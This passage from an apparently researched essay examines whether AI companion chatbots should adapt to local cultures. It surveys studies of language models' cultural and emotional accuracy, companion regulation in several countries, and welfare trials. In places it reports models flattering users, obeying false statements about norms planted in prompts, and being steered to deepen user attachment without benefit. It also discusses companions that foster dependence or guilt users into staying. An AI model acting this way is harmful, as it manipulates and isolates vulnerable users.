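A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's estimates differed between societies by the right amount. The four models averaged between 0.43 and 0.49, so a model would typically put two societies less than one point apart when the survey put them two points apart. The models also ranked societies poorly, with a correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33 between their estimates and the survey averages for a typical scenario. They did much better on flirting and kissing than on ordinary behaviour such as talking, perhaps because people write more explicitly about cultural differences in what they find vulgar.

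When the prompt named no society, the models' answers resembled the ones they gave for the United States. The American profile was the closest match of all 90 in three of the four models and the second closest in the fourth. But the answers were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. The models defaulted to their own portrayal of Americans, which is slightly different from a bias towards Americans' actual views. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), which tested three smaller models on scenarios from 75 countries, also found a default to the norms of English-speaking countries.

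About 70 per cent of the participants in the survey by Eriksson and colleagues were students, which makes it an imperfect benchmark. But asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its predictions, so the student sample is unlikely to explain its errors. The companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested emotion directly by telling six models, including DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 32B, to answer the questionnaire as a European American, a Mexican or a Chilean. They ran each prompt 190 times. In every role, all six models expressed connecting emotions more strongly than self-assertive ones. This pattern matched Latin Americans but not European Americans, who presumably supplied far more of the training text.

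The researchers suggest that training on human ratings could be responsible, because it rewards friendly, positive replies. A model trained this way may stay agreeable when asked to play someone proud or angry. The models from Chinese companies did not differ meaningfully from the others. The models' ratings correlated with one another at 0.72 on average, but with people's at only 0.47. Switching to a model from another country may therefore change a companion's emotional manner less than a buyer would expect.

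These results call for caution because the six models were mostly small or older, and because playing a character who feels proud is a different task from answering a user who does. The paper's text counts guilt as a connecting emotion and anger as a self-assertive one, but its table of emotions reverses them. If the table reflects the analysis, the results for negative emotions are unreliable.

### Local languages and named nationalities

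The simplest way to localise a companion is to have it speak the local language, which helps a little with norms. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in the languages of 16 societies, the correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The models' answers also differed more between societies. However, when the researchers tested every combination of four societies and four languages, the extra differences matched the real ones better in only two of the four models.

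People who share a language can also differ by country. Algerians and Saudis gave different ratings on the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model reproduced the difference, in Arabic or in English.

Prompting a model in the local language could even make its emotional behaviour fit the culture less well. Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave each model a point for every human pattern it reproduced and took one away for every pattern it reversed. When they translated the Spanish prompts for the Mexican and Chilean characters into English, GPT-4o mini's total rose from 3 to 6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 2 to 6, and the other four models improved too. The models apparently learned more about Latin American emotional habits from English text than from Spanish. A company that relied on Spanish alone to adapt its companion to Chile could end up with a worse fit than if it had kept the prompts in English.

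Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result in *Tears or Cheers?*, which covered 17 models, seven languages and 14 categories of emotion. A model could be consistent within a language without matching the emotional reactions of the people who speak it. They deliberately made the test hard by selecting material that seemed likely to provoke different emotions in different cultures, so it shows where models fail but not how often they would fail in ordinary conversation.

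Naming a nationality in the prompt has a different drawback. One might expect caricature, with every Japanese person bowing and every Brazilian in tears. In the test of everyday norms the error ran the other way, as the models made societies too similar. But they can still stereotype by making the people within a society too similar. Bhattacharyya and colleagues measured this with the effective number of answers a group uses on the six-point scale:

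N = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of answers at point i. If everyone gives the same answer, N is 1, and if answers are spread evenly over the scale, N is 6. N averaged 4.94 for real European Americans and 2.79 for the models playing them. For Mexicans the figures were 5.26 and 3.30. An app that asked its model for "a typical Mexican friend" would therefore tend to get much the same character each time. Raising the models' randomness setting made answers more varied in only two models and consistently more accurate in none.

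### Guidelines and local instructions

The broadest way for developers to shape a model's emotional manner deliberately is a written guideline that applies everywhere. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, gives the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and adds that the style can be adapted. In October 2026 OpenAI published an updated Spec, built around five values that include care and human agency, and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI reasoned that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. With fewer written rules about style, a model's manner will presumably depend more on training, and therefore on whoever judges its replies.

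A model with a worldwide default can still behave differently from place to place. OpenAI's Chain of Command sets out which instructions the model should follow when those from OpenAI, the app's developer and the user conflict. A company in Osaka could presumably ask for a more reserved manner, and one of its customers could ask for more warmth. Xiaoice's designers, by contrast, planned different personas for different regions themselves.

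OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is closer to China's ban on making dependence a goal than to Xiaoice's pursuit of longer conversations, but it is the company's own commitment and doesn't define which time is beneficial. Implicit support makes that hard to judge, because a user who chats about nothing for an hour because having company soothes him looks much like one who can't stop in the usage data. A developer who counted only conversations about problems as helpful would be applying a European American idea of support to everyone.

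Local instructions are more precise than a general guideline, but their accuracy depends on the person who writes them. When Arif and colleagues gave three models a false statement about a country's norms, the share of answers that fitted the real norm fell by 32 to 47 percentage points, even in cases where the model had answered correctly when it was told only the country. The models followed a statement because of how the prompt presented it, not because it was true. If a product manager in California writes that Japanese users hate questions about their feelings, the model will probably stop asking, whatever it learned about Japan in training.

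Further training can reduce the problem. After Arif and colleagues trained models on examples with false norms, 85 to 93 per cent of answers fitted the real norm despite a false statement, including for countries not in the training examples. The models did only slightly worse when the stated norm was true. But a companion trained this way could wrongly doubt what users say about their own lives. A user who writes "in my family we never say sorry" may be describing an unusual family accurately, and the model should believe her. The training would have to teach the model to distinguish claims about a country from what people say about themselves.

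The same instructions can also have different effects in different countries. In the experiment by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, people in Brazil, Germany and the United States found the warm, humanlike chatbot significantly more human than the plain one, while people in Egypt, India and Japan did not. The national groups were small, so the experiment may have missed real effects in those three countries. Even so, a developer should not assume that a style tested in one country will come across the same way in another.

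### Ratings by country and pluralistic alignment

A developer can collect ratings in each country and let the model learn from them, instead of describing a culture. The developer may fit a separate scoring model for each country, or a single one that takes the country as an input. This approach avoids relying on a product manager's beliefs and can pick up preferences that nobody has put into words. But it needs many raters who resemble the users in every country. Students paid to rate replies in Seoul may not want what a retired widower in Busan wants. Collecting ratings from more countries also wouldn't stop a model from flattering users, since it could learn to flatter users in each country differently.

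Pluralistic alignment refers to methods that make a model serve people with different values, instead of fitting it to one averaged set. Researchers distinguish three aims, some of which suit companions better than others.

A model can present a range of reasonable answers. If a user asks whether to confront a brother over money, it could explain why some families would want to discuss the matter openly and others would let it rest. This works well for advice but less well for comfort, since a grieving user doesn't want to be told about the different ways people grieve.

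A steerable model adopts the values or manner of a particular group or person on request. Most attempts to fit a companion to a culture use this kind of steering, which requires knowing who the user is.

The third aim is a matched distribution, in which the model's answers over many runs occur in the same proportions as a population's. If 60 per cent of Chileans would express their anger in some situation, a model playing a Chilean should do so in about 60 per cent of runs. This is useful for simulating surveys, though the test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues shows how far models fall short of it. It is a strange aim for a companion, because a reply drawn at random from the national range does not help a lonely person.

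### When a compromise is better than a tailored reply

Suppose a user tells a companion that he has failed an exam. Reply A says how painful that must be and invites him to talk about it. Reply B doesn't mention the exam again and suggests going on with the story they were writing together. Reply C says it is sorry, once, and lets him choose the subject. Two equally large groups of users would score the replies as follows, from 0 to 1:

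| | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Group 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

A developer who averages the scores will choose C, which is nobody's favourite. That choice may be reasonable, because C is the only reply that neither group dislikes. Sending A and B half the time each, to match the population, would give an average score of only 0.575.

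The result also depends on each group's share of the ratings. If group 1 supplied 70 per cent of them, A would have the highest average, at 0.69, and group 2 would get a reply that it scores at 0.20. C has the highest average only when group 1 supplies between about 42 and 64 per cent.

Now suppose the developer gives each group its favourite. Everyone whom the system identifies correctly gets 0.90. Members of group 1 who receive B by mistake lose 0.60, and members of group 2 who receive A lose 0.70, an average loss of 0.65. If the system misidentifies a share e of each group, the average score is

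0.9 − 0.65e

This is higher than C's 0.65 only if e is below about 0.38. Because a mistake harms group 2 more, that group gains from tailored replies only if e is below 0.36, while group 1 gains if e is below 0.42. At an error rate of 0.37, the developer would see a higher average than with C, even though group 2 would be worse off.

An error rate of 0.38 sounds easy to beat, but nationality may not beat it. Imagine that two countries differ by d standard deviations in how much they like replies such as A, that tastes follow a bell curve with the same spread in both, and that people above the midpoint between the two averages belong to group 1. A developer who goes by nationality alone will then misidentify a share

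e = 1 − Φ(d/2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The differences that Tsai and colleagues found in how much people value excitement give an idea of realistic sizes, although they don't measure tastes in replies:

| If tastes differed as much as the value placed on excitement | d | Users misidentified | Average score of tailored replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Americans and East Asians | 0.32 | 44% | 0.62 |
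| South Koreans and Japanese | 0.85 | 34% | 0.68 |

With these invented scores, going by nationality would be worse than the compromise for Americans and East Asians, and slightly better for Koreans and Japanese. The two approaches break even when the groups differ by about 0.6 standard deviations, which is larger than any difference between European Americans and East Asians in the meta-analysis. If a bad reply did more damage, for instance because the user was in despair, the difference would have to be even larger to justify the risk of going by nationality.

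Asking users how they like to be comforted is usually better than guessing from their nationality. If one question cut the error rate to 10 per cent, the average would rise to about 0.84, so the question would be worth asking unless annoyance lowered the average by more than 0.19 points. Some people who prefer implicit support might well be annoyed, since the question draws attention to their distress. The developer could ask it when the user sets up the app, long before they need comfort.

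## Whether emotional standards should be the same everywhere

A developer who could adapt a companion perfectly to emotional standards in Korea or Chile would still have to decide whether to do so. If emotional dependence harms people in much the same way everywhere, a companion that encourages it is a worse companion, even where local taste allows it. But people in different societies may mean different things by a good relationship, in which case a single standard imposes one society's idea on the others. Legislators have been deciding piecemeal whether standards should be the same everywhere, usually without discussing the question.

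### What the rules have in common

The table gives the position in December 2026, with changes that legislators have already passed.

| | China | South Korea | Japan | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure that it is AI | Always | Always, in advance | No specific duty | To minors; to adults only if they could be misled | Unless obvious |
| Time reminders | Every 2 hours, all ages | None in law | None | Every 3 hours for known minors; default time limits for children from July 2027 | None |
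| Crises | Intervene and alert a contact if life is in danger | No specific duty | No specific duty | Refer the user to a crisis service | No specific duty |
| Minors and romance | Banned | No specific rule; content review under way | No specific rule | Reasonable measures against it from July 2027 | No specific rule |
| Dependence | Providers may not aim for it or induce it | Proposals only | No specific rule | Children only, from July 2027 | Only through bans on harmful manipulation and exploitation |
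| Enforcement | Regulators; fines up to 200,000 yuan | Regulators; fines under the general AI law | Guidance without fines | Lawsuits by injured users; public prosecutors under the new law | Regulators; fines up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |

Disclosure is the only duty that comes close to being common, with four of the five requiring it. The version all four share is the weakest, which protects users who might otherwise mistake the companion for a person.

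Even American states do not fully agree with one another. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) identifies four shared themes: disclosure, safeguards for minors, crisis protocols and a ban on posing as a licensed professional. But the laws differ significantly in the products they cover and the duties they impose. They also differ in when protections for minors begin. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, many states' protections begin only once an operator knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, whereas California's new law requires operators either to establish every user's age or to protect everyone as if they were children. A fifteen-year-old who lies about her age could therefore have very different protection in two states whose laws sound alike.

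Xin Yanyan, deputy secretary-general of a centre for AI governance at Fudan University, is more optimistic. In Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), she sees "a degree of consensus" worldwide on five principles: transparency, doing good and avoiding harm, privacy, safety, and accountability. She is probably right, but these principles don't settle which specific rules to adopt. The safety principle, for example, supports China's call to a guardian and California's referral to a crisis line equally well.

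### Shared values, borrowing or the same news

Similar rules are evidence of shared values only as far as governments reached them independently, which is Galton's problem again. A related formula in statistics gives the number of independent observations that n correlated ones are worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation between them. If the four disclosure rules had a correlation of 0.5, a figure chosen only for illustration, they would count as about 1.6 independent decisions.

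The direction of influence also varies by clause. Singer and Sheehan suspect that Chinese officials adapted parts of California's SB 243, which the governor signed about eleven weeks before China published its draft. That is plausible for the rules on suicide, but it can't explain the disclosure rules, because China had required labels on misleading human-like dialogue since January 2023. The break reminders also had a domestic model in China's restrictions on video games.

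A third possibility is that officials in both places reacted to the same events, such as the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, rather than copying each other. Singer and Sheehan write that attention to his death led a Chinese standards body to list dependence on human-like AI as a risk in September 2025, a month before SB 243 became law.

A country that borrows a rule may still share the values behind it, because lawmakers choose what to borrow. China requires break reminders, as California does, but it applies them to adults and leaves out California's damages of $1,000 per violation for injured users. The differences between a rule and its possible model are therefore better evidence of what a government wants than the similarities.

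### Four positions

The case for a universal standard begins with welfare. Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, object that developers usually treat a user's goals as fixed and as independent of the AI. In a long relationship they are neither. "Socioaffective alignment" means fitting an AI to human goals while taking into account that the AI and the user's social and psychological world influence each other. If θₜ stands for the user's preferences at time t and aₜ for what the companion does, the idea can be written as

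θₜ₊₁ = g(θₜ, aₜ)

where g describes how the companion's behaviour changes what the user wants.

In a hypothetical case, a companion can either encourage a man to see his friends or keep him happily occupied at home. In January, he rates a year with friends at 70 points and a year at home at 40. If he spends the year at home, his preferences shift, and by December he rates it at 80. A developer who measures satisfaction at the end of the year will keep him at home, although he would have refused this in January. Kirk and colleagues' argument does not depend on where the user lives, though they do not propose a law for all countries.

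A more modest position is to set a common minimum standard and let local standards vary above it. Its best philosophical support comes from Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he argued that developers should look for fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, instead of trying to establish which morality is true. He considers several ways to find such principles. One is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same rule for different reasons, as they may with human rights. Another is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose rules without knowing their own place in society.

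Someone behind a veil of ignorance would not know whether they were a lonely widow in Changchun, a 15-year-old boy in Fresno or a shareholder in a companion app. They would presumably accept a ban on companions that beg users not to leave, because contented users lose little by it and dependent ones may gain a lot. New York's ban on chatbots presenting themselves to minors as friends is a harder choice, since an isolated child might lose something of value. This reasoning supports a short list of protections better than a long one.

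Advocates of adaptation think even a short list of universal rules may not work as intended. Ge and colleagues call for AI development to include the perspectives of culturally diverse groups. The strongest evidence for adaptation is probably the experiment in which writing a letter asking for support raised Asian American students' stress hormones. A universal rule that companions should encourage distressed users to open up would seem sensible in California but could make some people feel worse.

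Some proposals with a national label don't depend on a national culture. 董 and 汪 draw on foreign experience to propose what they call a Chinese solution for the world. They want clearer definitions, separate duties for direct and indirect providers, attention to users' mental condition, and risk tests before launch. Lawmakers in other countries could adopt all four without accepting Confucian ideas.

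The remaining position leaves the matter to the individual user. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill made the classic argument that society may restrict an adult's conduct to prevent harm to others but not for the adult's own good. The legal scholar Cui Jingzi's proposal for separate controls over a companion's affectionate functions would put something like this into practice. The parental controls that Ambrose prefers are a version for families, although parents then make the choice and their child may disagree.

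Mill made an exception for selling oneself into slavery. He thought such a contract was invalid because it uses a person's freedom to give that freedom up. Emotional dependence is much milder and people do recover from it, so the exception hardly justifies a ban on companions. But it gives even a strict liberal a reason to protect the user's ability to leave.

### What the trials found

A universal welfare standard needs evidence that companions affect people's welfare, preferably in more than one country. Short-term studies are encouraging. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues found that a session with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study, the benefit appeared consistently over a week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. A therapist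 makes the same point in TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* (2026). This relief is worth having, but a week is too short to tell whether users have begun to neglect their friends.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a longer trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, with researchers from MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 US adults to one of nine versions of a daily task with ChatGPT for four weeks. Each version combined one way of communicating (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended).

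Voice chatbots at first seemed to protect people from loneliness and dependence better than text chatbots, but this advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones did, but tended to make them less emotionally dependent. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less.

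That last result attracts the most attention but is the weakest evidence of cause. The researchers assigned tasks at random, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of ChatGPT left people better or worse off than going without it. The trial does show, fairly convincingly, that emotional conversations aren't necessarily the ones that create dependence, so a rule that kept chatbots to impersonal subjects might not reduce dependence at all.

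Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the companion's manner itself, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They worked with about 3,500 people in Britain and altered how strongly a model sought a relationship with its user. A steering vector is a direction v in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. Adding a multiple of it,

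h′ = h + λv

turns the trait up when λ is positive and down when it is negative, with h as the model's original activity. The researchers could therefore give people different "doses" of the same behaviour.

People found a moderate level of relationship-seeking most appealing. Over repeated conversations, they enjoyed the relationship-seeking model less, yet they grew more attached to it and more intent on seeking AI companionship. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. Wanting something more while liking it less is a familiar pattern in research on addiction. It is also a problem for developers who treat returning customers as proof of benefit. But the trial doesn't show serious harm, and attachment after a month is much less serious than the isolation that lawmakers fear.

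The two-year Finnish study that Beijing Review cites covers a more realistic period, but it was not an experiment.

No comparable trial as large as these two appears to have been run in China, Japan or South Korea. The closest is a South Korean study, *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It followed 176 university students who talked for four weeks to Lee Luda, a chatbot whose first version Scatter Lab withdrew in 2021. Loneliness was lower after two weeks and social anxiety after four. Both changes were small, and the study had no control group, so they could reflect the end of exams or the tendency of people who join a study in a bad month to feel better in the next.

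So the evidence gives more reason to be concerned everywhere than to apply the same rule everywhere. At least in Britain, designers can strengthen users' attachment without improving their lives, and no known mechanism limits this to British users. But no comparable trial has measured how much attachment forms in Shanghai or Osaka, at what dose, or with what consequences. A regulator could still hold companies everywhere to the aim of not leaving users worse off, and require local trials to find out which designs meet it.

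Even that aim involves a value judgement. Suppose a woman reports that she is content, sleeps well and has stopped seeing her sister. Researchers who measured only her mood would record a success. Under the Chinese measures, which protect users' real relationships, the lost contact would count as damage. Researchers can find out how often this happens, but not whether it is bad.

### Who speaks for a culture

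The most serious difficulty with adapting companions to each culture arises where the state restricts debate. The Chinese measures require providers to respect social morality and ethics, an emphasis that Latham & Watkins also find in China's other AI rules. In practice, officials decide what counts as social morality, and censorship makes disagreement hard to see. A company that adapts to "Chinese values" as the regulator describes them may therefore be following the regulator's views rather than its users' values.

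Private surveys and users' own choices are better sources, and they don't always support the official view. Democracies have a weaker form of the same problem. Technology companies have tried to write American state laws, and legislators at hearings understandably give more weight to parents who have lost a child than to adults who are quietly fond of a chatbot. Still, Americans who dislike the resulting laws can campaign against them openly.

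Advocates of adapting AI companions to local norms tend to understate how hard it is to accommodate people who dissent from those norms. Adaptation treats a norm as shared by everyone in a community, although for some members it is the source of the trouble. If a gay man in a conservative town has come out only to his companion, and the developer has fitted its advice to local norms about family duty, it may gently recommend marriage. He probably opened the app to get away from that advice, and it isn't better for him just because most people in his town agree with it.

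It is also unclear which culture should count for migrants. A student who moves from Shanghai to Vancouver could get a companion fitted to China, to Canada or to Chinese Canadians. The third option would average together people born abroad and people born in Canada, whose expectations of chatbots differed slightly in the Canadian study. Letting her choose is a good solution, but the companion would then be adapted to her individual preference, with culture setting only the default.

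Norms also change, at very different speeds. European Americans' ideal of calm changed only slightly in two decades. Opinions about the technology seem far less settled, and young adults in YouGov's poll were much more hopeful about AI companions than older people. California replaced its first rules for children and companions eleven months after adopting them. A company could reasonably design for a taste for calm or excitement that changes slowly, but a rule that "Japanese people" or "Americans" reject AI partners might soon be out of date.

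### The universal standard has an address too

Defenders of adaptation can argue strongly that, at present, a small number of American companies would likely write any universal standard. OpenAI's Model Spec and Apple's adult rating already apply in Japan as well as the United States, and leading models default to their own picture of Americans when nobody specifies a society. Even if developers sincerely intend to serve everyone, the standard they produce can still be American custom applied worldwide.

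Legislators have similar ambitions. California's Adam's Law "stands to become the national blueprint", its co-author says in *A Victory for Children*, a press release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla. Chinese scholars offer their country's approach as a model for the world. Since both approaches are meant to spread, it would be odd to call one universal and the other cultural.

The reply refutes the view that a standard is neutral if it names no country, but it does not show that such a standard is wrong. People in Seoul might want a rule against making users feel guilty for logging off even if it came from a San Francisco office. Xin cites foreign research on chatbots that induce this guilt, and City-Yuwa's translation of the Chinese measures contains a rule against obstructing a user who wants to leave. It is better to judge a rule by whether people elsewhere accept it for their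 own reasons than by where it came from, and on Gabriel's account that acceptance is the relevant test.

The test also counts against some of the industry's habits. Chinese and American models share an agreeable manner that may come more from how developers train them than from America, and nobody has asked any population to approve it.

### An adult who wants to talk to nobody else

Suppose a 41-year-old woman has talked to an AI companion most evenings for eight months, knowing that it is software. One night she writes that it is the only one she wants to talk to. She does not mention suicidal thoughts and has not asked for advice.

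She may have made the remark after a bad day at work or a recent bereavement, or as a compliment to the companion. It could also be the latest step in a long withdrawal. The law would intervene in very few places. In China, the provider must be able to guide users on emotional boundaries, and must remind her prominently that she is talking to AI if it detects excessive dependence. California, the EU, South Korea and Japan would probably require nothing new in response to this one remark.

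On the welfare view, the right response depends on which meaning is correct, and that can't be determined from the sentence alone. A companion with a long memory could detect that she used to mention a sister and two colleagues and no longer does. It might then answer kindly, decline to agree that nobody else matters, and ask after the sister. This would require surveillance, since the company would have to keep and analyse a record of her friendships to protect them. The welfare view also doesn't support suddenly turning cold. A sudden change of this kind caused Replika's users great distress in 2023, and none of the trials suggests that abruptly withdrawing affection sends people back to their friends.

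A common minimum standard would only prohibit a companion from claiming to need the user, making the user feel guilty for leaving, or discouraging the user from seeing other people. Each operator could then decide whether its companion should mention other people. An inspector could check compliance from the text without knowing anything about the user's life. The weakness is that a companion could follow every rule and be pleasant each evening for ten years without ever asking about anyone else in the user's life.

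The manner of a companion's reply is easier to adapt to a culture than its purpose. The companion might suggest going somewhere with other people, without bringing up her feelings, to a user who finds it painful to ask for support, and ask directly whether something has happened if the user is used to speaking openly. Both replies could be sensible, but a developer who chose between them by nationality would often choose wrongly. If a user has stopped talking to people because of her family, a reply that appeals to family closeness could end the only conversation she still has.

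A defender of choice would say that she is an adult who has said what she wants, and that people have always been free to prefer books, pets or prayer to other people's company. The companion could offer once to remind her about friends or to limit its own hours, and drop the subject if she declined. The main objection is Kirk and colleagues' argument, because eight months with the companion may have helped to produce her preference. Any close relationship can do this, however, as when a husband changes what his wife wants. But a company can test thousands of versions of the companion on its customers and keep the one that changes them most profitably, which is a reason to restrict the company's methods more than the woman's choice.

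All four positions forbid the companion from sincerely telling her to give up everyone else, at least if it does so to keep her as a customer. They differ on fiction. If she had asked for a yandere, the obsessively jealous lover familiar from anime and Zeta's catalogue, a reply such as "then never speak to anyone but me" would be what she asked for. A defender of choice would allow it, and a developer in Tokyo might add that local readers know the type and don't take its demands as advice. Under a strict welfare standard, it would matter whether, after eight months, she still hears the line as fiction.
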